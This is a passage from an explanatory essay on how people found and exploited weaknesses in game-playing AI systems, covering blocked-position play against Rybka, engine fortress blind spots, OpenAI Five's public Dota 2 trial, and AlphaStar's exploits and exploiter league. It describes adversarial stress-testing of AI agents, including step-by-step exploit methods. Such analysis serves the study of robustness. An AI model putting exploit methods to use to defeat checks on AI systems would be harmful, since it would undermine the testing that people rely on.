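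Tests between engines missed some of this. The Swedish Computer Chess Association rated programs mostly by playing them against each other, and had calibrated the scale with 337 games against Swedish players from 1987 to 1991. In August 2000 it lowered every rating by 100 points because the programs were doing worse against people than the list implied. The association named human learning as one possible reason. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, argued that the drift had continued. The top programs had since gained about 200 points on the Swedish list, yet players rated 2550 or more were doing as well against computers as five years earlier.

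### Nakamura against Rybka

By 2008 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura could not expect to beat Rybka, then the top engine, in an ordinary game. He beat it anyway in a three-minute game on the Internet Chess Club, which Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, reconstructs:

1. Rybka began with the Grob, a weak opening. Nakamura made no attempt to punish it and invited the engine to gain space by advancing its pawns, until the position was completely blocked.
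2. He gave up both rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka was now well ahead on material, but its own rooks had no open files to use.
3. Both sides shuffled their pieces, and the fifty-move draw came closer.
4. To avoid the draw, Rybka made a pawn break, meaning a pawn advance that forces the position open. This was a serious mistake.
5. Rybka, very short of time, then missed a chance to set up a fortress of its own. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate on move 271.

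The fourth step follows from how the engine compared moves. Suppose it evaluated its position as three pawns ahead. Once the fifty-move limit came within the search horizon, every quiet move led to a draw and scored 0. If a bad pawn break still left the engine one pawn ahead by its own evaluation, the break scored +1, so the engine preferred it to a draw. Fritz's pawn moves in Mackenzie's game also restarted the fifty-move count, but they happened to do no harm.

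Copeland watched live as several masters, including Nakamura, worked out this approach by trial and error over multiple games. At first they managed only draws by closing the position, but later they found ways to win. The engine did not change between games and repeated the same strategic mistakes. Readers commenting on Mackenzie's post that year also described a long series of blocked games against an account called TransWarp, some of which lasted more than 300 moves. Nobody seems to have recorded how many attempts failed.

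The fast time limit makes the result harder to interpret. Nakamura had only about two-thirds of a second per move on average, but Rybka was also short of time and might have defended better in a slow game. Still, more time might not have corrected its evaluation of the blocked position, since fifteen minutes did not correct Fritz 9's.

### How the weakness stopped mattering

Programmers had been working on closed positions for years. IEEE Spectrum reported that around early 2004 ChessBase began adding more chess knowledge to Fritz, so that in quiet positions it would favour lines that brought its pieces to better squares. Previously it had often chosen between nearly equal moves because their scores differed by a millionth of a pawn. The changes did not measurably weaken it against rival engines. Sonas described another possible fix, lowering the score of positions with all 16 pawns still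 on the board. An engine adjusted this way would open lines early and avoid blocked positions, but it would evaluate them no more accurately when they arose.

Engines also became so strong in other respects that people could seldom exploit the weakness. In June 2005 Rustam Kasimdzhanov got a closed position against a free version of Fritz, but he had to open it to make progress, ran short of time and settled for a draw. That month Hydra, a program running on 64 computers, beat the world's seventh-ranked player, Michael Adams, by 5½–½. Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). Kramnik estimates in his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* that humans had no chance at all by around 2010. Naroditsky said in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a match of four or five games.

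Arimaa, a game inspired by Kasparov's defeat, has rules designed to make it hard for computers. It uses a chess set but lets a player take up to four steps per turn, which creates too many possible turns for programs to search far ahead. Humans stayed ahead for longer than they had in chess, but a program by David Wu, who later created KataGo, beat them in 2015.

### Fortresses in modern engines

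An engine that learns from self-play can correct the old error of overvaluing material in blocked positions if its training games include such positions that end in draws. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods, was losing to Stockfish but set up a fortress. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated itself as seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, which normally means a more than 99% chance of winning, but the game ended in a draw.

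Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position to their own network, without search. It rated a draw as the most likely result, at 76%, and gave a 93% probability to the only move that held the draw. In another game, Leela trapped one of Stockfish's rooks, much as Bronstein had trapped Hitech's. The researchers' network favoured the trapping move, but no longer did so when they removed the white pawn that made the trap work. This suggests that the network had recognised the trap rather than merely learned to favour that move. These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often each engine is right about fortresses.

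Learning from self-play does not guarantee good judgement either. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on 53 positions that chess players had devised or collected to confuse engines. They included fortresses and blocked positions of a type named after the physicist Roger Penrose. Using a smaller training setup than their main one, and a million simulations per position, they compared several versions:

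| How AlphaZero trained | Share of test positions solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.64% |
| Self-play that could start from the test positions | 96.23% |
| Self-play from a random part of the set, tested on the rest | 88.24% |
| Self-play from one Penrose position, tested on another | 11.76% |

The researchers supplied starting positions but no solutions, so the program could work out the answers itself once its games reached positions of the right kind. The last two rows show that practice on a varied sample carried over well to other positions in the collection, but practice on one Penrose position helped little with another. How far such improvement spreads is also a question for Go programs that developers have trained against the ring attack.

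Stockfish still had trouble with fortresses in April 2025. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, describes a game in which Leela gave up its queen to build one. Stockfish rated the position as essentially a certain win and later sacrificed a rook to try to break through, but the game was drawn after 132 moves. Stockfish still won the match. Stockfish 19, released later, may evaluate such positions differently.

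McShane also reports that a version of Leela adapted to start without one of its knights had just beaten Nakamura 14–2 in online blitz. Nakamura was then second in the world and knew as much as anyone about blocking a position against an engine. Stockfish's blind spot is of little use to a player who cannot survive long enough to set up a fortress, and in both of these fortress games the opponent that did so was another top engine.

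## An open public trial: OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

For four days in April 2019, the research organisation OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, partly to find out whether people could exploit it. This was a broader test than chess engines had faced, since only a small circle of chess masters ever worked seriously on beating them.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players start in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three paths, or lanes, towards the enemy base, and towers defend each lane. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team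 sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

### The one-against-one bot of 2017

OpenAI began with a smaller version of the game, in which one hero fights another. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes testing the bot against increasingly strong players. On the game's rating scale, 58% of Dota players were below 3,000 and 99.99% were below 7,500.

| Date in 2017 | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's result |
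|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Tester | 1,500 | Beat the tester |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Won most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Barely got its first win |
| 7 August | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 August | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 August | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 August | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, the top one-against-one player | 8,300 | 6–0 |
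| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The three professionals who played on 7 August all expected Sumail to work out how to beat the bot. He won two of three games against the 9 August version, but lost all six against the newer one and called it unbeatable.

Pajkatt's single win came from buying a healing item called a magic wand early, luring the bot into a fight and then healing. The bot was normally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand, because the developers had left that purchase off the list of items used in training, and they then added it. Self-play fixed another weakness that week without the developers' help. A new version of the bot began taking heavy damage at the start of each game, apparently as bait to make its opponent attack, and after more training the bot learned to counter the trick. More self-play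 would not have fixed the wand weakness, because an early wand could not appear in the training games while it was off the list.

OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the game's annual championship, and invited players to beat it by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games. The successful exploits were of three kinds:

- **Creep pulling.** A player attracted the bot's creeps as soon as they appeared and led them away. Repeating this left dozens of creeps chasing the player around the map, while the bot's tower slowly fell.
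- **Early speed.** Two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. That allowed a quick first kill, and the player then needed only one more.
- **Early spells.** Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

The last of these took great skill, but leading creeps around the map mostly requires thinking of it. OpenAI did not report how many games people won, so a loss rate can't be calculated from the event. The event still showed that six games against the best specialist in the world had been a poor test for tricks of this kind.

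OpenAI thought it could fix each exploit much as it had fixed the problem with the wand. For the full game, it wrote, it would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen. When it announced the public trial two years later, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known clever strategies could exploit the one-against-one bot, but did not know how far they could exploit OpenAI Five.

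### How OpenAI Five trained

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the later system. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero and chose an action 7.5 times a second. Over ten months the system played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

In 80% of training games, both teams used the latest version of the network. In the other 20%, the opponent was a past version. Berner and colleagues included these games to keep the network from losing its ability to beat older strategies and cycling through the same strategies, which can happen in plain self-play.

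Each past version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and training picked it as an opponent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

A new copy joined the pool every ten training iterations, with a score equal to the highest already there. Whenever the current network beat past version $i$, that version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions and $\eta$ was 0.01. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Versions that no longer posed a problem therefore dropped out of use, and those that still won games stayed. Dividing by $p_i$ stops a version from losing points faster merely because training picks it more often.

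All these opponents came from the same training history, so playing them could expose the network again to strategies it had forgotten, but not to ones that no version had tried. To widen the network's experience, the developers randomised which heroes played, each hero's starting strength and speed, and the items it bought. A script chose the purchases, and in training it added and removed items at random, partly following what people usually buy for each hero. This was a more general version of the fix made after Pajkatt's win.

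The developers also intervened when, during training, the bots fell into the habit of moving all five heroes along a single lane and fighting whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. The developers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving, although a later experiment showed that this had helped little.

### A smaller game, and the match with OG

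OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2. It could use 17 of the 117 heroes, and the developers removed items that let one player control several units at once. During the public trial, a member of OpenAI's Dota team, nadipity, opened a Reddit discussion in which a player calculated that 17 heroes can form 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full set.

OpenAI had tried training the bots with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. The bots reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the added heroes, but they were not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time.

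The small pool also made it easier to choose heroes before each game. A program took the network's estimates of who would win for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams and applied minimax to the alternating picks. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) called this a quick hack that would break with a full hero pool. A pool of 117 heroes would give some 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> pairings to evaluate.

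Opponents had to choose from the same 17 heroes, so people looking for a weakness had far fewer strategies to try than in the full game.

In August 2018 OpenAI Five won three games and lost five against a team of commentators and three teams of professionals or former professionals. In one of the losses, the audience had chosen OpenAI Five's heroes. In all three wins the humans surrendered within 25 minutes, while the losses all took more than 35. This fits Berner and colleagues' description of its play early in training, when it sought large group fights and had no way to recover if the other team avoided them and it fell behind.

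From October 2018, OpenAI Five won all twelve listed match games, ten against three professional teams and then two against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April 2019. The games against OG lasted 38 and 21 minutes. Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) credits most of the victory to correct split-second decisions in fights. It also describes how the program kept pressure on its opponents by paying gold to revive dead heroes at once, which is often a sign of frustration in human players.

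Two wins are far too few to put a useful upper limit on the loss rate, and there were other reasons for caution. In a forum thread about the match, started by the pseudonymous AI writer gwern, one commenter pointed out that professionals had little reason to practise a 17-hero game when real tournaments paid money. Gwern thought that OG had never put the program under enough pressure to show whether it still played badly in long games. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that one showmatch does not prove a broad understanding of what the human community can come up with, and give this as their reason for opening the system to the public.

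### Four days in the Arena

The OpenAI Five Arena ran from 18 to 21 April 2019. Anyone could register to play against the program or alongside it. Irpan had predicted that somebody would find a trick that the program handled badly, and that professional teams would try to beat it for the publicity.

One of OpenAI's researchers explained in nadipity's discussion that OpenAI used a frozen version of its bots, exported from training a few days earlier. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, human teams took advantage of this by repeating whatever had worked for them.

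These are the competitive results that Berner and colleagues report:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Human teams | 3,193 |
| Games | 7,257 |
| Wins for OpenAI Five | 7,215 |
| Wins in which the humans abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| Losses for OpenAI Five | 42 |
| Human teams that won at least once | 29 |

The 99.4% win rate that OpenAI publicised counts every abandoned game as a win. People often left when they were losing, and some left straight after an unfavourable choice of heroes, before play had begun. A few probably had technical or personal reasons. Including and excluding these games gives two loss rates:

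$$\frac{42}{7257} \approx 0.58\%, \qquad \frac{42}{7257 - 3140} = \frac{42}{4117} \approx 1.0\%.$$

The first figure counts every abandoned game as a human loss. The second leaves those games out, which is the same as assuming that the humans would have won them as often as the games they finished. Since people mostly leave games that are going badly, the true figure is probably between the two.

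Press reports mix up some of these numbers. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* pairs 4,075 wins, the total without abandoned games, with the percentage that includes them. WIN.gg reports that 42 teams won, but 42 was the number of games that teams won.

The first human win came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the trial, according to GamesBeat. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won it in 45 minutes. The game was longer than either game against OG, which again fits the pattern of 2018, though it is only one game.

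WIN.gg adds that only three teams had beaten the bots by the 1,000th game. If each had won once, the bots' loss rate roughly doubled afterwards, from 0.3% to 0.6%. People may have been learning, but there were too few losses to be sure. At a constant loss rate, the bots would lose three or fewer of the first 1,000 games by chance about one time in six.

One team won ten games in a row, which luck cannot explain. GamesBeat reported that teams that won at least once had a 24% win rate, and even at that rate, the chance of winning any given ten games in a row is less than one in a million.

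Players often named split-pushing as the way to beat OpenAI Five. In split-pushing, one or two fast heroes avoid the main fight and destroy undefended towers in another lane. When the opposing group turns back to stop them, they leave and attack somewhere else. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, and five heroes who move together can defend only one place. A commenter in gwern's thread described split-pushing as the usual answer to grouped attacks, but said that the heroes best suited to it were not among the 17 available heroes. Neither GamesBeat nor WIN.gg describes how the team with ten wins played, so split-pushing is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the streak.

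The program also lacked some of the information that a human sees on the screen. One player pointed out that it could not see where Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, had landed. Its heroes walked in, took damage and only then walked out. An OpenAI team member agreed during the trial that the developers had missed some observations of this kind. More self-play would not easily have fixed this, because every copy of the program lacked the same information.

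### Two readings of the same trial

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses, but that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The result gave OpenAI more confidence that people could make future AI systems robust and hard to subvert.

In the essay that argues for measuring generality rather than skill, Chollet cites the same trial as evidence that OpenAI Five was "very brittle". Chollet wrote that it had beaten champions, but players who were not champions found within days strategies that reliably beat it.

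The first evidence for Brockman's reading is that only 29 of 3,193 teams (0.9%) ever won. Those 29 teams had 42 wins between them, and one team had ten of those. The other 28 shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. The winners were also strong players. GamesBeat counts 115 players who beat the program, with an average rating of 6,500, when about 5,000 was enough for the top 5%. If creep pulling or anything as simple had worked, word would presumably have spread and weaker teams would have won too.

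Chollet's reading rests mainly on the streak. One team beat the bots ten times in a row, with at most four days to learn how, so the bots' 99.4% win rate across all opponents is little reassurance. The 24% figure also supports his reading, but less than it seems to, because it covers only teams that had already won and so overstates how well similar teams would do. If it pools all their games, those teams played about 175 in total, or six each, against an average of 2.3 for all teams. They may have learned from the extra games, or just had more chances to get lucky.

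The two claims are mostly compatible when stated precisely. Brockman claimed that nobody found an *easy* exploit, and the results support this. Chollet claimed that some non-champions could win reliably, and the results support this for one team and perhaps for a second, which WIN.gg credits with a shorter streak. "Players" in general did not learn to win reliably. "Very brittle" therefore seems too strong a description of what most opponents faced, but Brockman's optimism about systems being hard to subvert does not follow either, since a single capable attacker is enough.

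It is also unclear whether the streak came from an exploit in the sense used here. The team repeated its success ten times, but it may have done so by using a specific weakness or by playing better all round. The bots' loss to a professional team like Alpha Red could easily have come from better all-round play. Only a study of the games could show which explanation is right, and Berner and colleagues give the number of losses without describing how the humans won.

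### What four days can establish

The Arena was a far better sample of ordinary opponents than any showmatch. Thousands of teams of many skill levels played, OpenAI did not choose them, and they could use any strategy the restricted game allowed. The overall loss rate is a good estimate of how often the bots would lose to similar teams.

The trial was weaker as a search for the worst case. The average team played between two and three games, hardly enough to notice a pattern and test it, whereas the masters who learned to beat Rybka needed many attempts. It helped attackers that the bots were frozen, but they could play them only on OpenAI's servers. Entry was free and successful teams appeared on a public leaderboard, but there was no prize to encourage professionals to spend weeks preparing. OpenAI did not keep the system open to the public after the trial, partly because every update to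 Dota 2 would have required more training, so nobody could find out whether other teams would have learned to repeat the ten-game streak.

After the Arena, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, using the final settings and about a fifth of the computing power. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, although it had not trained specifically to beat that system. The public's 42 wins are therefore very weak evidence of how far OpenAI Five was from perfect play.

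## Hidden play on a ranked ladder: AlphaStar

In the summer of 2019, a few months after OpenAI's Arena, DeepMind tested its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, under nearly opposite conditions. OpenAI had told players they were facing an AI and let them play it repeatedly, whereas DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously in ordinary ranked games so that opponents would play as they would against any stranger.

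In StarCraft II, two players usually compete on a map. Each picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Workers gather resources, which players use to add buildings, improve their technology and raise an army. Players see only what is near their own units, so they have to scout. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games run in real time and last about ten minutes.

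### Ten secret wins and a public loss

DeepMind first tested AlphaStar in secret against two professionals, with both sides playing Protoss on a single map. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg, and Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* reports that he had practised for the match with about a hundred games as Protoss. A week later AlphaStar also won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) places among the ten strongest Protoss players.

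Neither professional could learn much from one game to the next, because DeepMind used a different agent each time. It had trained hundreds of agents against one another and then picked the five that, as a mixture, were hardest for the others to beat. David Silver, who co-led the project, called them the "least exploitable" set, but that description covers only strategies the other agents had used.

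DeepMind revealed the ten wins in a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa played one more game live. His opponent was a new agent that had trained for seven days and had to move a camera around the map, as people do. MaNa beat it by harassing its base:

1. He loaded immortals, which are powerful ground units, into a flying transport called a warp prism and brought them to the edge of AlphaStar's base.
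2. AlphaStar turned its whole army round to meet them, instead of keeping a few units at home.
3. MaNa picked the immortals up and flew out of sight before the army could catch them.
4. The army set off again, the warp prism came back, and the army turned round once more. MaNa kept this up.
5. AlphaStar had the stronger economy but did little with it, and went on relying on stalkers, a basic ranged unit. MaNa used the time to build an army around immortals, which are good against stalkers, and then attacked and won.

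Viewers pointed out that a single phoenix, a flying unit that can shoot other flying units, would have stopped the warp prism. AlphaStar instead chased it with oracles, which can't attack flying units. A commenter on the forum report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* said the problem was that the agent responded to the warp prism perfectly consistently. MaNa could trigger the same mistake whenever he wanted, so it fits the definition of an exploit, even though he had only one game to use it.

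### Why did it lose?

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies progress in AI, gives three possible explanations for AlphaStar's loss. The agent may have coped badly with the camera, may have trained for too short a time, or may have had easily exploitable flaws all along, which MaNa found in his sixth game.

Korzekwa suspects the first two mattered most. The new agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army, as you would expect of a player that can no longer see everything at once. It had also trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa.

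DeepMind's figures make the training explanation less convincing. TLO's opponents had trained in a week-old league, whereas the camera agent trained for seven days against an existing one. DeepMind reports that the camera agent's internal rating passed 7,000, about level with the agents that had beaten MaNa in December, and that it was almost as strong as a similar agent without the camera. Both agents' ratings came from games between agents, so they could not reflect a weakness that no agent attacked.

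Korzekwa also found the third explanation hard to dismiss. People outside DeepMind could not tell whether any agent in the league had harassed a base in this way. If none had, the December agents might have lost to the same trick.

A longer series against one agent would have helped to show whether a professional could quickly learn to exploit it. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) reports that several of Irpan's friends wanted such a series. Irpan expected DeepMind to keep switching agents, because playing a professional repeatedly with the same agent seemed strictly harder.

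### How speed can hide weak judgement

Most of the public argument was about AlphaStar's speed. StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute, and DeepMind reported averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

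Average action rates hide short bursts. According to Irpan (2019), AlphaStar's limit over the shortest period was 600 actions per minute across five seconds. That allowed 50 actions, and the rule let the agent use most of them within one second. Viewers saw the game's own counter reach 900 and even 1,500 actions per minute.

Korzekwa compared five-second peaks in actions per minute from AlphaStar's games against MaNa with peaks from 15 games between professionals, separating combat from other play. In the second game, MaNa's highest peak was 615 and AlphaStar's was 495. But MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where each command mattered. Professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450 after excluding pointless and economic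 commands. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds six times, and its combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every win over MaNa.

This is one person's classification of a fairly small sample, and Korzekwa says he is no expert on the game. The gap is large enough that AlphaStar probably had a big advantage in combat, but this does not prove that speed alone won the games.

Speed can make a bad plan work. In the fourth game AlphaStar kept building stalkers although MaNa had immortals, which is normally a losing choice. It attacked from three directions at once, pulled damaged stalkers out of range in time, and wore the immortals down. A slower player with the same plan would probably have lost, and the plan's weakness would have been obvious. MaNa said afterwards that AlphaStar had won because of its unit control, and that its worst habit was being slow to move on to more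 advanced units. AlphaStar lost the live game because of that habit.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained small versions of AlphaStar under different limits on how fast they could act. The version trained under the limit they had settled on reached a test rating of 1,540. Halving that limit lowered the rating to 1,536, doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411, and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. They suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining combat skills instead of learning a variety of strategies.

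### A league with built-in exploiters

DeepMind rebuilt AlphaStar during 2019 to play all three races. The new version had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind also made the search for exploits an organised part of training, more explicitly than the developers of any other program described so far.

Networks first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth. This alone made them better than 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents then started from these networks and played one another for 44 days. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent, called a player, as a future opponent. By the end, the league contained almost 900 of these copies.

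DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, compares the arrangement to practising with friends. A good practice partner does not have to beat everyone, only to expose the weaknesses of the person who wants to improve. The league therefore had three kinds of agent:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
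| Purpose | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find weaknesses shared by the whole league |
| Opponents | Themselves and one another (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past main exploiters and main players they can no longer beat (15%) | The current main agents, or past versions of them as easier practice | All past players |
| When the system saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
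| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every saved copy | After a saved copy, with a 25% chance |

If a main exploiter finds that an early rush beats the Zerg main agent, the system saves a copy of the exploiter in the league and resets the original, which then trains to find another way to win. The main agent keeps playing against the saved copy until it learns to stop the rush. A main exploiter is therefore an adversary that trains against a particular victim, but the victim keeps learning too.

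How often the main agent meets each past player depends on how well it is doing against it. Agent $A$ meets player $B$, out of a set of candidates $C$, with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest opponents. If $p$ is 2 and the agent beats three players 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, the weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25. It then plays the third in 96% of these games and never plays the first. Equal weighting, as in fictitious play, would give each a third. Vinyals and colleagues point out that a rare but effective exploit can get lost in an equal mixture, because an agent can ignore it and still have a high average. Their rule pushes the agent towards beating everyone in the league.

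Exploiters rarely win with this weighting when every opponent is much stronger. Main exploiters that win too few games therefore use $f(x) = x(1-x)$, which favours opponents they beat about half the time.

### Did the exploiters help?

To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained smaller leagues with parts left out, using one map and only Protoss. Main agents alone reached a test rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers separately scored how well each league's best mixture of players resisted exploitation by other populations. With the same additions, that score rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

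Another comparison shows how a rating can hide a weakness. Agents trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of those that also practised against difficult past players. But the researchers also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, which averaged 46% for plain self-play and 71% for the mixed method. Plain self-play left agents far more likely to lose to something they had once been able to beat.

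Exploiters also reveal rock-paper-scissors cycles, which an Elo rating can't represent. Among the league's Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million such cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. They counted a cycle only if each player in it beat the next at least 70% of the time. An exploiter can be a poor player overall and still be useful for training.

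Over the 44 days, the main exploiters became less successful, which the researchers take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. The main agents also did better against 17 strategies kept out of their training, such as an early attack with cannons. Both results are encouraging, but each main exploiter had a limited number of steps before the system reset it, so it may have run out of steps more often as the main agents improved.

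In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent report that exploiters given specific goals were much better at spotting weaknesses than exploiters without goals, the kind AlphaStar had used. This is a reason to think that AlphaStar's exploiters missed some weaknesses.

Relying on human games may also have narrowed the search for weaknesses. The researchers had good reason to use human data, since the small version of AlphaStar reached a rating of only 149 without it. However, training also penalised agents for departing from the imitation network's choices. An exploiter that starts from human play and is penalised for leaving it will probably find weaknesses that a human might stumble on, but seems less likely to find a strategy that no human would ordinarily consider. The league is still a serious attempt at a hard problem, and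 researchers have since proposed similar training with many opponents as a defence for Go programs.

### Anonymous games on the European ladder

The main agents then played against people. On 10 July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, announced that experimental versions of AlphaStar would play on the European ladder. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* sets out the terms. Players could opt in, and most did, but they would not be told which games were against AlphaStar. The usual matchmaking system chose the pairings, and the results counted towards players' ratings. AlphaStar did not learn from these games, so each version was frozen.

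DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar's speed and vision before the ladder games. On the ladder, its fastest bursts ranged from 571 to 823 effective actions per minute depending on race, below the human maximum for each. That comparison has the problem Korzekwa identified, since people can produce huge counts by holding down a key. More reassuringly, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380, none of them in combat, in replays that players believed showed AlphaStar. TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper, wrote that the agent's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman.

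AlphaStar played 360 ladder games in all. For each race, the imitation network played 30 games, a version from day 27 of league training played 60, and the final version played 30. The final results were:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

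All three ratings fall in Grandmaster, the highest league. About 90,000 people were active enough to have a rank, so these percentages put roughly 60 players above the Protoss agent and a little over 200 above the Zerg agent. TLO's rating was about 6,336. On the ladder, the final agents were therefore extremely good but not superhuman, and the paper does not call them superhuman.

AlphaStar's agents lost 29 of their 90 games, or 32%, while OpenAI Five lost about 1% of its games in the Arena. The difference doesn't show that AlphaStar's agents were weaker, because the ladder pairs players with others of similar rating, whereas anyone could enter the Arena.

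Thirty games also leave a wide margin of error. The paper gives the chance of a player rated $r$ beating one rated $r_i$ as approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this formula, 30 independent games fix a rating only to within about 250 to 300 points either way, at 95% confidence. The order of the three races is therefore uncertain, and so is whether any of them was as strong as TLO. The Grandmaster-level estimate is sturdier, since even the low end of the range for Zerg is still in about the top half per cent.

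### What players noticed, and what they could not test

People soon tried to work out which opponents were AlphaStar. The Dutch player and commentator Lowko became suspicious during a game he was winning. After the game was plainly lost, his opponent lifted its buildings into the air and dropped workers into his base to fight. The replay showed that the opponent never assigned units to hotkeys. As far as Korzekwa knows, nobody at that level plays without them. Players then looked for the same habit to identify other games that AlphaStar had probably played.

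Korzekwa lists several odd mistakes from those replays. The agents trapped themselves in their own base with their buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy, and kept to a failing plan, as the January agent had done when it chased the warp prism. Skilled human players almost never make these mistakes. Korzekwa thinks the replays suggest that training generally did not teach the agents to defend against exploits like MaNa's.

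This evidence is informal. Players shared the games they found interesting, they could not be certain that each opponent was AlphaStar, and some of the games were probably against the two earlier versions. The replays show that some versions made these mistakes, but not how often they made them, whether the final agents still did, or whether anyone could have provoked them on purpose.

To answer that, someone would have had to play AlphaStar repeatedly, knowing it was an AI, and the test was designed to prevent this. Blizzard explained that DeepMind wanted to see how AlphaStar did when people used their usual mix of strategies. Anonymity suited that purpose well, because many players would have experimented if they had known they were facing an AI, and the rating would then have partly measured how good they were at beating computers. The opponents were also strong, and DeepMind did not choose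 them.

Because AlphaStar played under hidden identities, a player who saw it wall itself in could not ask for another game to try to make it happen again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games did not directly measure "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". When players identified the accounts during the day-27 test, the team stopped the test, although AlphaStar's rating was still rising, and spread the games of the final test over several accounts. This was the right decision for measuring ordinary strength, but games against people who had recognised AlphaStar and were starting to adjust would have been the most useful for finding exploits.

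MaNa would have been a good candidate for such games. When DeepMind announced the Grandmaster result in October, he said the new limits made for compelling games, but that as a professional he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

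## Trained adversaries against Go programs

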